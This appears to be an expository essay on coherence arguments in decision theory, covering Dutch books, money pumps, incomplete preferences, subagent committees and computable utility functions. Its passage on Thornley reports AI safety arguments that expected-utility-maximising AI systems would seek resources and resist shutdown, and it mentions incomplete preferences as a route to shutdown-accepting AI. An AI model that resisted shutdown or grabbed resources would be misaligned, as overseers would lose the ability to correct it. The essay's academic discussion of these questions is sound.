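| She sells a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy for 70p, and the sale is off unless her 10pm credence is 0.9 | 70p, minus £1 if they are healthy | 0 |
| At 10pm, if her credence is 0.9, she buys a £1 ticket on kebabs being healthy for 90p | −90p, plus £1 if they are healthy | 0 |
| Total | −4p | −4p |

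Delia violates Reflection, the principle that an agent should defer to the credences it expects to have later. It seems reasonable to distrust the opinions you will hold when drunk, and Christensen gives illness, drugs and fading memories as further reasons for distrust. Yet Delia would be irrational if every sure loss revealed irrationality. On Mahtani's test, her loss does not show that she is irrational. Suppose "credence" in the first two bets means something else, so that the statement about her 10pm credence is false even when she is drunk. She loses 4p on the first bet and the second is called off, but the bookmaker, who can see her actual credence, still sells her the last ticket for 90p. If kebabs are healthy, she ends up 6p ahead.

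The bookmaker's knowledge needs limits too. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in the morning that the cricket will be cancelled, and 3/4 by lunchtime because clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who knew in advance how this credence would change could buy a ticket from them for 50p in the morning, which pays £1 if the cricket is cancelled, and sell it back for 75p at lunchtime. Such a bookmaker could exploit anyone who changed their mind. Mahtani therefore allows him to see only the agent's current credences.

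Bets placed over time have also been used to argue for a more attractive principle, conditionalization. In Christensen's example, his credence that there will be red wine at dinner is 0.7, but his credence in red wine given that there are sausages is 0.9. If he learns only that there will be sausages, his new credence in red wine should be 0.9. Critics object that the bets depend on beliefs held at two different times, and beliefs at different times need not agree. Armendt, whom Christensen quotes, replies that the argument is directed at the agent's commitment, already held at the start, to revise its beliefs in some other way. Mahtani leaves open whether this argument passes her test.

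A drawback of her test is that an agent can pass it without being fully certain that nothing is both red and green all over, since "red" could mean "round" and "green" could mean "heavy". Anyone who considers that agent irrational needs an argument that does not rest on logical form.

### Sure gains for incoherent agents

The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses 20 cents by buying both tickets, but it would just as readily sell them at the same prices and gain 20 cents. In "Scotching Dutch Books?" (2005), the philosopher Alan Hájek called a set of bets that guarantees a gain a "good book" and used the idea to challenge the standard argument.

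If the two parties to a Dutch book swap sides, the agent's sure loss becomes a sure gain, and the set of bets is called a good book. An agent that breaks the rules of probability can therefore be offered some set of fair bets that guarantees it a gain, while an agent that obeys them cannot. The possibility of sure gain seems as good a reason to break the rules as the possibility of sure loss is to obey them.

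Hájek's own repair is to consider all the bets that an agent would accept, not only those at its fair prices. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain is willing to pay 50 cents for the rain ticket, but would rather pay 40. A bet is acceptable if the agent considers it fair or favourable. An incoherent agent still faces a sure loss from some set of acceptable bets, because fair bets are acceptable. The proof of the converse theorem also works for bets with a positive expected gain, so no set of acceptable bets guarantees a coherent agent a loss.

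The mirror-image argument, that incoherence opens an agent to sure gains, no longer works because coherent agents can also make sure gains from acceptable bets. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and buys a ticket on each for 40 cents. It spends 80 cents and collects $1 whatever the weather, since the winning ticket pays $1. Only incoherent agents, however, are open to sure losses.

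This restores the asymmetry between gains and losses, although it does not establish which an agent will meet more often. An incoherent agent could do very well if others kept offering it bets that they were sure to lose. But the good book is not much of a threat to the view that a Dutch book is a sign of inconsistency. If the agent considers a price fair to both sides, and one side is certain to profit, the agent has misjudged the price whichever side it takes.

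### Preferences with gaps

The objections so far concern credences. The most important dispute about preferences is over completeness, the condition violated by the agent that could not rank a painting against a bundle of old letters. Such an agent has a gap in its preferences, and adding a dollar to one option need not make it prefer that option. Having to choose doesn't give it a ranking either, since it can choose arbitrarily without valuing the two equally.

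In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that writers on AI safety overlooked such agents. These writers claimed that, according to certain theorems, an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no such way. The writers concluded that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, and would therefore probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

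Thornley goes through the theorems they cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem does concern sure losses, but it constrains credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closest. It shows that a policy for choosing actions in response to observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probability to every possibility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

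Some readers replied that the title was wrong. One offered a short theorem. It assumes that for any two worlds, an agent has a price it would pay to move from the first to the second, which is negative if it would need compensation. It also assumes that no round trip has a positive total price. An agent that would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, must then require compensation to move from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepts the proof, but reserves the name "coherence theorem" for a result showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid domination. The short theorem excludes only cycles, and it assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which an agent with gaps in its preferences does not.

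The argument about the title is mostly about wording. It matters more whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited. Thornley's rule is that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent has traded the painting and a dollar for the letters, and someone then offers it the painting alone for the letters, it would be accepting something worse than what it gave up. Under the rule it keeps the letters, which doesn't go against any of its preferences.

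Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. The rule would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. It would have known that turning down X could lead only to something worse, so it would not have turned X down.

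The second assumption is strong. If an agent gives up X in the hope of something better and is unexpectedly offered only Y and Z, the rule may forbid both. Thornley replies that we can then blame the loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson denies that an agent can rationally escape money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. A natural objection to such plans is that they require the agent to turn down something it prefers. This is a serious problem for an agent with cyclic preferences, which must refuse a swap even though it likes each one. The objection has much less force against Thornley's agent, which never has to refuse anything it prefers.

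Chrisoula Andreou defends even some agents with cyclic preferences. A smoker, for example, might always prefer to have one more cigarette, since one makes no noticeable difference, but would rather have smoked none than ten thousand. On Andreou's view, as Thoma (2024) reports it, an agent should not end up in a worse "appraisal category" than it could have reached. If the smoker could have had a life she would call good, she should not end up with one she would call terrible, so she has a reason to stop even though each further cigarette still seems preferable. Thoma agrees with much of this but notes that the view is revisionary. Many decision theorists think the requirements of rationality apply only to one moment at a time, while Andreou's requirement applies to a whole series of choices.

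Much of the case for utility functions depends on completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot maximise expected utility in the sense of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that Gustafsson's money pumps against violations of transitivity and independence also assume completeness. It adds that some proposals for AI systems that would accept being shut down rely on giving them incomplete preferences.

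### Committees that no one can exploit

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested in "Why Subagents?" (2019) that agents with gaps in their preferences could arise from several simpler agents acting together. Suppose a brother and sister own their possessions jointly and make a swap only if both agree. The brother prefers the painting to the letters because it would fetch more money. The sister prefers the letters because their grandmother wrote them. Each would like an extra dollar, but a dollar would not change either one's mind.

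If the brother and sister hold the painting, they will refuse to swap it for the letters, because the brother objects. If they hold the letters, they will refuse to swap them for the painting and a dollar, because the sister objects. Nobody can lead them through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off, since they make only swaps that both like. But no utility function for these possessions fits what they do. To fit the first refusal, the painting must be worth at least as much as the letters, and to fit the second, the letters must be worth at least as much as the painting and a dollar, so the painting would have to be worth at least as much as itself and a dollar.

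A market can behave in the same way. Each trader may have a utility function and make only trades that benefit both parties, yet no single utility function may describe the market as a whole. The trades that the siblings or the market will accept depend on what they already hold, but the usual proofs assume that an agent's preferences do not depend on such facts about its past.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would often want to close the gaps in its preferences. For example, suppose the siblings expect one of two offers tomorrow, with equal chances. Compared with what they have now, the first is worth 3 more units of utility to the brother and 1 less to the sister. The second is worth 1 less to him and 3 more to her. If each keeps a veto, they will refuse whichever offer comes and gain nothing.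 If they agree today to accept either one, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so both do better by giving up their vetoes. They will then respond to these offers exactly as a single agent would if its utility were the sum of theirs.

This is a good argument against permanent vetoes, but it doesn't show that every gap will close. The siblings have to foresee the offers and agree on how likely they are. They also need a way to bind themselves, because tomorrow one of them will want to back out. If only the second offer were possible, the brother would have no reason to agree to anything.

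A single person with gaps in their preferences may also see no improvement in the mixtures that such agreements produce. For example, someone who cannot rank a career in accountancy against one in music may also be unable to rank accountancy against a gamble that will almost certainly make them a musician and will otherwise make them an accountant with an extra dollar. If a mixture is better by every standard they have, they can choose it without ranking the two careers.

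### The diner who pays to be hungry again

A hungry diner might pay for a superb meal and, once full, happily pay a fee to be hungry again at once so that she can enjoy another. She would then be back where she started, with less money. By the definition of a money pump, whoever took the fee has exploited her, but she would think he had done her a service.

The example relies on people often caring about changes as well as the states they end up in. A defender of utility functions can reply that we have described the outcomes too coarsely. The diner hasn't returned to where she began, because she has now eaten a superb meal. The online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* includes the suggestion that, strictly speaking, an agent's preferences are between complete ways the world could be, including their entire past and future. "Hungry" and "full" are abbreviations that leave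 out what the diner cares about.

On that description, the diner has an ordinary utility function. Suppose she values each meal at 10 units, and the meal and the return to hunger together cost her the equivalent of 3. Each round leaves her 7 units better off. She can still make mistakes, such as paying one person five dollars to restore her appetite when another would do it for one. Her preferences must still be consistent, but the requirement applies to what she wants from the meals.

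However, this defence works for any agent. Whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it behaves that way and 0 to every other history. The agent with the fruit maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which it pays for its swaps. If we may always redescribe the outcomes, no agent is exploitable, and the claim that rational agents have utility functions rules out no behaviour.

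A comment in *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another online discussion, objects that preferences over entire futures are of little use, since nobody can know how an action will affect everything that comes after it. The discussion also includes a practical argument for acyclic preferences, which is that if we had only the idea of preferences that allow cycles, we would need to invent acyclic ones, because they are much better for thinking about systems that choose by predicting the results of their choices. This argument no longer claims that rationality requires a utility function, only that a utility function describes many agents well. That claim could be false only if we limit the functions we allow, for instance to simple ones. A function that adds up the value of the diner's meals and subtracts the fees is simple, but one that lists every swap the agent with the fruit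 will ever make is not.

We might also ask whether the agent would approve of the whole cycle. The diner would gladly plan her evening around it. But someone who repeatedly leaves one partner for another who seems better may see each step as an improvement and still be dismayed by the pattern. The charge of irrationality then relies on the person's own view of the pattern, which is a better basis than an observer's choice of how to describe the outcomes.

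Doubts about utility functions also affect predictions about advanced AI, since some arguments that AI systems will become relentless maximisers assume that utility functions describe those systems. Even if these doubts are justified, a highly capable system with alien preferences could still be catastrophic.

### Cycles as a waste of thinking time

A different response to the diner rejects the idea that a preference is a willingness to pay for a swap. The usual argument needs someone who can turn any situation into any other for a fee, and no such person exists. Suppose instead that a preference is a step in deliberation. An agent starts with option A in mind, then thinks of B, prefers it and provisionally chooses it. It then thinks of C, prefers that to B and switches again. Then it notices that it prefers A to C and returns to A. Unless something stops it, the agent will repeat this cycle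 forever.

On this account, the agent loses thinking time. If it treated A, B and C as equally good, it could stop comparing them and look for an option D that is better than all three. The account also fits the case of the diner. She wants to eat a meal before she is hungry again, but merely thinking about the two states does not make her go back and forth between them, so she can decide on an evening of several meals and stop deliberating.

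Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses a similar argument, which he attributes to Gustafsson. An agent with cyclic preferences over three options can make no stable choice when offered all three, because whichever one it picks, it prefers another. This problem exists even if nobody charges for swaps, so being open to exploitation is only a symptom of it. But Levy points out that the argument assumes the agent's preferences between pairs of options stay the same when all three are available. An agent might prefer B to A when those are the only two on offer, but not when C is also available.

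The claim about thinking time has the same gap, because whether an agent gets stuck depends on how it searches. Suppose a program compares A with B, compares the winner with C and then stops. It always finishes after two comparisons, even if its preferences are cyclic. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers the options, which may be a fault, but it wastes no time. Cycles therefore waste time only in agents that keep returning to options they have already considered, which is probably a common way to deliberate but not the only one. Treating all three options as equal can also lead to a worse choice. If only A and B are available, an agent that has good reason to prefer B but has declared a tie might pick A.

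Incoherent credences are harder to fit into this account. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is offered both tickets for $1.10. If it prices the tickets separately, it values the pair at $1.20 and should buy. If it notices that exactly one ticket will pay, it values the pair at $1 and should refuse. An agent that notices this but keeps both valuations could switch endlessly between buying and refusing, just as an agent with cyclic preferences could cycle through three options.

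But an agent gets stuck in the loop only if it recognises that the two tickets together are the same thing as a guaranteed dollar. An agent that never notices this calculates the tickets' expected value, concludes that they are a bargain, buys them and loses 10 cents. It could still use its credence of 0.6 in rain to decide about an umbrella without difficulty. It wasted no thought, but it got the wrong answer about the tickets. The argument from accuracy fits this case better, since credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth whatever the weather. The equivalence is easy to see with two tickets, but with a hundred related statements the agent may need a great deal of calculation to see that two packages of bets always pay the same.

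## The view that a utility function must be computable

Some people hold that a rational agent has a utility function on complete worlds and that a program must be able to compute it. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls this view reductive utility. They hold it even though a complete world can settle infinitely many questions, so a program that tried to read its whole description would never finish. Checking a hundred related statements, by contrast, may take far too long but would eventually end. Demski describes reductive utility in order to reject it and recalls hearing it defended only in conversation, so we have to assemble the case for it from several places.

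### Reductive utility

On this view, a world is a possible physical configuration of the universe. The universe is made of some basic stuff, perhaps quarks or vibrating strings, and a list of independent true-or-false statements about that stuff determines everything else. Demski allows small departures, such as beliefs about where in the universe the agent is.

The utility function takes a world of this kind and returns a number. The number can depend on things the agent will never observe, but not on anything missing from the world's description. If there are moral facts, for example, they must follow from the physical ones. An agent that cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can identify either in a list of facts about quarks.

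The view also requires the function to be computable, so a program must be able to approximate the utility of any world as closely as we ask. One could accept the rest of the view without this requirement, but an agent has to be able to use its utility function. If it chooses by searching through possible outcomes and scoring each one, something has to produce the scores, and if the function is part of the brain, some physical process has to carry it out. This argument is convincing for a chess program, which scores positions it can describe completely, but less so for an agent in the physical universe, which never has a complete description of any world to score.

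It is also hard to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. If a program produces everything the agent does, a preference that no program can compute seems to make no difference to its behaviour. Although most things people care about seem like things a program could evaluate, the computability requirement excludes some simple preferences, because every computable utility function is continuous.

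### Why computable utility functions are continuous

Suppose a program computes a utility function U. Given any world w and a margin of error of δ/2, for any positive δ, the program halts after finitely many steps, so it reads only finitely many of the answers that describe w. Let n be the position of the last answer it reads.

Now let w′ be any other world that has the same first n answers. When the program runs on w′, it reads the same answers, goes through the same steps and prints the same fraction r. Since r is within δ/2 of both utilities,

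|U(w) − U(w′)| ≤ |U(w) − r| + |r − U(w′)| ≤ δ.

All the answers after the nth can therefore change the utility by at most δ. This makes U continuous, meaning that two worlds that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

A computable utility function on these worlds must also be bounded above and below. Suppose there were no limit to how many answers the program might read when run with a margin of 1. Then there would be no limit among the worlds whose first answer is "true", or none among those whose first answer is "false", because if both groups had limits, the larger would apply to every world. We can then choose a first answer that leaves no limit, a second answer that leaves no limit among the remaining worlds, and so on. These choices describe a world on which the program never halts, which contradicts the assumption that it always does. So for some number N, the program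 never reads beyond the first N answers. It can therefore print at most 2ᴺ different fractions, and every world's utility is within 1 of one of them.

This second result depends on describing worlds by answers to true-or-false questions. If an outcome is instead a real number, such as an amount of money, the utility function that returns the number unchanged is computable and has no upper limit.

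### The button and the endless coin

Demski's example of an excluded preference involves a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a sequence with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press, so in 0001000… the agent presses the button on the fourth day.

A program could search for a 1 and print 10 if it found it, but in the world 0000… it would search forever. No program can compute the utility correctly for every world. If we ask for the utility of the all-zero world to within 1, a correct program must print a number between −11 and −9 after reading some number n of zeros. It will print the same number for a world that starts with n zeros followed by a 1. That world has a utility of 10, so the program is wrong by at least 19.

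Giving the program a finite description of the world, such as the code that generates the string of zeros and ones, would not solve the problem. The code might print a 1 only when some other program halts. Valuing this world correctly would then require deciding whether the other program ever halts, which no program can do in every case.

The button is artificial, but people have preferences with the same structure. Someone who wants a species never to die out, or a promise never to be broken, cares about something that no finite stretch of history can confirm. A defender of reductive utility can offer a computable substitute, such as making a press on day t worth 20 × 0.99ᵗ − 10 and never pressing worth −10. A program then needs to read only 528 days to find the utility to within 0.1, because a later press would add less than 0.1. But the original agent cared only about whether it ever pressed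 the button, while an agent with this utility function hardly cares whether it does so after the second year.

The St Petersburg gamble, in which the prize starts at 2 units of utility and doubles with each toss until a coin lands heads, is another example. In one possible world, the coin lands tails forever. Whatever finite utility we give that world, for every n there are other worlds that share its first n tosses and have utilities of 2ⁿ⁺¹ or more, so the function cannot be continuous. If the prizes stop growing at the 20th toss, the function becomes computable, since a program needs to read at most 20 tosses.

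Both examples are long-standing problems for decision theory. An agent that is always willing to put off pressing the button for one more day may never press it, and an agent that maximises expected utility should give up any finite amount to play the St Petersburg gamble. A defender of reductive utility may therefore consider it an advantage that the view excludes both examples.

### Choices with no best option

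The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has defended computable utility functions against Demski. One of her arguments is that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy, where a policy is a plan for what to do in every situation.

Demski's button allows optimal policies, since every plan that includes a press achieves 10. If we add a small reward for waiting, no policy is optimal. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, and never pressing it is still worth −10. Pressing is then worth 9 on day 1, 9.5 on day 2 and 9.99 on day 100. Whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would be better, but if it waits forever it gets the worst result. Choosing the day at random does not help, because the expected utility of a random plan is an average of numbers below 10, so it is also below 10, and some fixed day is worth more.

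Continuity guarantees that a best plan exists. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts each day and its utility depends continuously on the whole string of choices. Take an endless series of plans whose utilities get closer and closer to the highest level that any plan can approach. Infinitely many of these plans begin with the same act, infinitely many of those share a second act, and so on. The plan made up of these shared acts matches infinitely many plans in the series for any given number of days, so by continuity it reaches the highest level itself. With the button, the shared acts are "wait, wait, wait…", but that plan is worth −10, so utility isn't continuous and the argument fails.

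The lack of an optimal policy does little harm to an agent that commits to pressing the button on day 100, since it comes within a hundredth of a unit of anything it could have achieved. The danger is to an agent that reconsiders every morning, because it always finds that waiting one more day would be slightly better and so never presses the button.

A computable utility function also doesn't guarantee that an agent can follow the best plan. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study consumers who must choose bundles of goods whose quantities a program can compute. They cite the logician Georg Kreisel's examples of computable utility functions that have no computable maximum within the consumer's budget. For every affordable bundle that a program can compute, there is a better one that is also affordable and computable. Richter and Wong prove that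 a computable best choice does exist if the utility function is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. This is a common assumption about shoppers, but there is no obvious reason for preferences over whole worlds to satisfy it.

Kosoy's other argument is about the order of research. In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and argues that theorists should thoroughly understand the simplest interesting case before they generalise. She thinks they do not yet understand agents with computable utility functions well enough. Her advice is sensible, but a theorist could follow it and still think that an agent with an uncomputable utility function is perfectly rational.

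Like Demski, Kosoy rejects the part of reductive utility that defines preferences in terms of fundamental physics, because the agent would have to redefine what it wants whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she thinks we can avoid this problem without giving up utility functions. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps them but replaces ordinary expectations with another kind.

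### A computable von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Lopez-Wild's theorem, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2025, gives conditions on an agent's preferences that guarantee a computable utility function. This gives a more precise answer to the question of what uncomputable preferences would mean for a computable agent.

The classical theorem proves that a utility function exists, but does not in general give a way to calculate it. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can write the function out. But economists often work with infinite sets of outcomes, such as all amounts of money, and with gambles whose outcomes are normally distributed. An economist who wants to predict someone's choices by comparing expected utilities needs the function itself.

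The classical proof places each option on a scale from a bad gamble R, with utility 0, to a better gamble S, with utility 1. It shows that the right point on the scale exists, but not how to compute it. An obvious method is to offer the agent a choice between the option and an even chance of R or S, then keep halving the interval in which the utility must lie. But if the utility is exactly 1/2, the method may never get past the first choice. A program can confirm a strict preference when it finds one, just as it can confirm that one number is larger than another by calculating enough digits. If it has found no preference so far, though, it cannot tell whether the agent is indifferent or the preference is too slight to have shown up yet.

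Lopez-Wild therefore requires programs to recognise only strict preferences. His outcomes belong to a space with a list of simple points that come as close as we like to every other point, as fractions do to the real numbers, and a program can compute the distance between any two simple points. A simple gamble gives fractional probabilities to finitely many simple points, so it has a finite description. Two gambles are close if we can turn one into the other by slightly changing the prizes and moving a small amount of probability. Lopez-Wild calls preferences "computable continuous" when they meet two conditions:

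- Small enough changes to a gamble never overturn a strict preference. If the agent prefers Q to P, it also prefers every gamble sufficiently close to Q.
- For every simple gamble D, one program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to D, and another can list everything it considers strictly worse. The programs list regions, each containing all the gambles within some distance of a simple one, and a single method must produce the lists for every D.

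The theorem concerns an agent with preferences among all gambles on such a space. If these preferences are complete, transitive and computably continuous, and satisfy the classical conditions of independence and continuity, then there is a computable utility function u whose expected values rank the gambles exactly as the agent does. Any other computable function that represents the same preferences equals au + b, where a and b are computable numbers and a is positive.

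The proof uses a program that works on many comparisons at once. Suppose the utility of a simple gamble D is exactly 1/2. The program compares D with mixtures of R and S in which the chance of S is 0.499, 0.5, 0.501 and every other fraction, switching between the comparisons so that none holds up the rest. The comparison at 0.5 never finishes, but the ones at 0.499 and 0.501 do, and they show that D's utility lies between those numbers. However small the margin of error, two comparisons close enough together, one on each side of 1/2, will eventually finish.

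If D is better than S or worse than R, the program mixes D with one of them to get a gamble that falls between R and S. For instance, D has a utility above 2 exactly when the agent prefers an even chance of D or R to having S for certain, because the even chance is worth half as much as D. Simple gambles can approximate any other gamble as closely as we like, so the program can find the utilities of those gambles too. The utility of an outcome is the utility of the gamble that yields it for certain.

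The same method works if the preferences come from outside, for example from an experimenter who reports a person's choices. The theorem is therefore useful both to philosophers who want to know when an agent counts as computable and to economists who want to predict what people will do.

The method needs two gambles, R and S, of which the agent prefers one. A program can search for such a pair, but if the agent is indifferent between all gambles, the search never ends. The theorem still holds for that agent, because a constant utility function is computable, but no search could establish that the agent is indifferent between all gambles. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, encounters a related difficulty in constructive mathematics, where a proof may not assume that every statement is either true or false. Prasad's agents can assert only the preferences they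 have enough information to verify, so being unable to compare two gambles is different from being indifferent between them. Prasad constructs preferences that satisfy versions of the classical conditions but have no continuous utility function. Prasad recovers the theorem by assuming that we can say in advance either that some gamble is better than another or that the agent is indifferent between them all.

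### What the theorem covers

Lopez-Wild also proves part of the converse, that a computable utility function produces computable continuous preferences if the set of outcomes is computably compact. A set is computably compact if, whenever an infinite list of regions covers it, a program can find finitely many of those regions that already cover it. Nobody knows whether the converse holds without this restriction. Infinite strings of true-or-false answers form a computably compact set, so the theorem holds in both directions for worlds described in Demski's way.

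The agent with the button therefore cannot have computable continuous preferences. It considers never pressing the button worse than an even chance of 10 or −10, but considers pressing it after a million days better than that chance. These two worlds are very close, since their descriptions agree for a million days. However close we require the worlds to be, a small change can still reverse the preference.

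Yet a program could easily compare simple gambles for this agent. We can take the simple worlds to be strings that contain only zeros after some point, each described by its digits up to that point. A program can check those digits for a 1 and calculate the exact expected utility of any simple gamble. The agent's preferences are uncomputable only in the sense that no program can judge worlds from their infinite descriptions. The agent may never need to make such judgements, so it is much less puzzling that a computable agent could have uncomputable preferences.

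The theorem also excludes utilities with no upper limit. It covers all gambles, and without a limit we could construct a St Petersburg gamble with infinite expected utility, which the classical continuity condition does not allow. The theorem therefore excludes an agent that values every extra dollar equally, although economists often use such agents to represent indifference to risk.

Richter and Wong had already connected computable preferences with computable utility in their 1996 paper and in *Computable preference and utility*, published in the 1999 volume of the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*. In the 1996 paper, a preference between two bundles of goods is computable if some program, given code that generates the quantities in each bundle, answers "yes" exactly when the consumer prefers the first. Richter and Wong prove that every computable preference has a computable utility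 function and that every computable utility function gives a computable preference. Because programs generally cannot compute indifference in this setting either, Richter and Wong build the utility function from strict preferences alone.

Richter and Wong's theorem has the full converse that Lopez-Wild's lacks. They also derive continuity from computability instead of assuming it, even when the program receives code instead of digits. But their theorem doesn't involve gambles. Their utility function only orders bundles, and its cube would order them equally well, so the sizes of the gaps between utilities have no meaning. In Lopez-Wild's function those gaps are meaningful, as any calculation of expected utility requires. His theorem also applies to quantities that no program can generate, which Richter and Wong exclude from the start.

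### Why study computability instead of efficiency?

A computable utility function may still take longer to evaluate than the universe will last. Lopez-Wild recognises this, and thinks people can probably compute only what they can compute efficiently, if cognitive scientists are right to model the mind as a limited maximiser of expected utility. He still defends computability as a middle ground between the ideal agents of traditional decision theory and realistic models of particular minds. Complexity theory is more useful in practice, but it is very difficult and many of its basic questions remain open. Computability theory leaves out limits on time and memory, so we understand it much better. It is also general enough for philosophers who want norms that do not depend on the details of a particular brain or machine.

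He adds that looking for an efficient way to find a utility function makes sense only if there is some way to find one, and his theorem gives conditions under which there is. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) makes a similar case for using computable probability theory to model the credences of more realistic agents.

If no program can do something, no fast program can do it either, so an impossibility result in computability theory applies to every realistic agent. A proof that some program can do something doesn't show that a realistic agent can, because the program may be too slow. Lopez-Wild's theorem about utility is a proof of this second kind.

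In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proves that there are no computable finitely additive probability measures. Such measures add up over any finite number of incompatible events but may fail to add up over infinitely many. The argument for continuity suggests why they are not computable. Suppose each whole number in a lottery has probability 0 of winning, although some number is certain to win. Bets on finitely many events cannot exploit an agent with these credences. But suppose a program must calculate the probability that the winner is in a given set, which it receives as an endless list of yes-or-no answers, one for each number. It reads only some finite number n of answers before it replies, so it cannot distinguish the set of all whole numbers, which has probability 1, from the set of the first n, which has probability 0. An agent can therefore be coherent in de Finetti's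 sense even if no program could compute its credences.

### Uncomputable utilities and sure loss

The same is true of utility. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that it will press Demski's button one day. It then expects the world's utility to be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. A bookmaker offers utility tickets, which pay the world's utility, and button tickets, which pay one unit if the agent ever presses the button. In every world, twenty button tickets pay exactly 10 units more than one utility ticket. The agent prices the twenty button tickets at 18 and the utility ticket at 8, which is also a difference of 10, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

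If the agent instead priced the utility ticket at 9, the bookmaker could sell the agent that ticket and buy twenty button tickets from it for 18. The agent would gain 9 units from these trades but then pay out 10 more on the tickets than it collected, so it would lose one unit whether or not it pressed the button. The agent's two prices are inconsistent, and a program could find and correct this without computing the utility of any world.

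The general proof that coherent prices are safe from Dutch books covers any agent whose expectations are averages of a bounded utility function over the possible worlds, whether or not that function is computable. An agent can become exploitable by miscalculating its expectations, but this can also happen when the utility function is computable.

The agent that gains a little by waiting each day comes closest to a sure loss. If it always waits, it ends up with −10, when it could have had 9 on the first day. But this takes infinitely many choices, and de Finetti's bookmaker has only finitely many bets. Someone who thinks that endless sequences should count, or that a rational agent must have an optimal policy, has an argument for continuous utility functions.

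Neither argument requires the function to be computable, because some continuous functions are not. Suppose an agent faces an endless row of switches, one for each program. Turning on the kth switch gains 2⁻ᵏ utility if the kth program halts and loses 2⁻ᵏ if it runs forever, so the best plan is to turn on exactly those switches whose programs halt. The utility function is continuous, because the switches after the nth can change the total by at most 2⁻ⁿ. But a program that computed the function could determine whether any given program halts by computing the utility of turning on only that program's switch. No program can do this for every program, so the function is not computable.

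The remaining argument is that an agent has to calculate with its utility function. Lopez-Wild's theorem supports requiring the function to be computable if the agent must rank every gamble on complete worlds and a program must be able to recognise the agent's strict preferences. An agent that always has only partial information about its world may be able to choose without meeting either condition.

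## The view that only expectations need to be computable

No agent sees a complete world. It learns and acts on partial facts, such as that the bus is late or that another day has passed without anyone pressing the button. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that an agent therefore needs to work out only how good such facts are, and that the utility of a whole world need not be computable. The mathematics behind this argument comes from Richard Jeffrey, who published his theory of decision in 1965, and Ethan Bolker, who proved its main theorem.

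### Events without worlds

The theory starts with a collection of events, such as "it rains" and "I take the bus". For any two events, the collection also contains "both happen" and "at least one happens", and for every event it contains "this doesn't happen". Mathematicians call such a collection a Boolean algebra. Textbooks usually build one from worlds, so that "it rains" is the set of all worlds in which it rains. Jeffrey and Bolker need only the logical relations between the events. In their theory, a world would be an event so specific that no detail could be added to it. Bolker's theorem assumes that there are no such events, since we can always make an event more specific by saying how one more coin toss lands.

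Jeffrey's theory treats the agent's own acts as events too, and the agent ranks only events that it considers possible. In Savage's theory acts are not events, and the agent must rank every imaginable way of assigning outcomes to circumstances. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

Each of these events A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which is how good the agent would expect things to be if it learned that A was true. If A and B are incompatible, the two numbers must satisfy the averaging rule:

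V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a guest may bring wine, flowers or nothing. The agent has a credence of 0.2 in wine, which has desirability 10, and 0.3 in flowers, which have desirability 5. The desirability of "wine or flowers" is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5 = 7. The 10 for wine is also an average, over good and bad bottles, and we could divide those further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage distinguishes the utility of a final outcome from the expected utility of an uncertain prospect. Jeffrey doesn't need this distinction because his theory doesn't require any outcome to be final.

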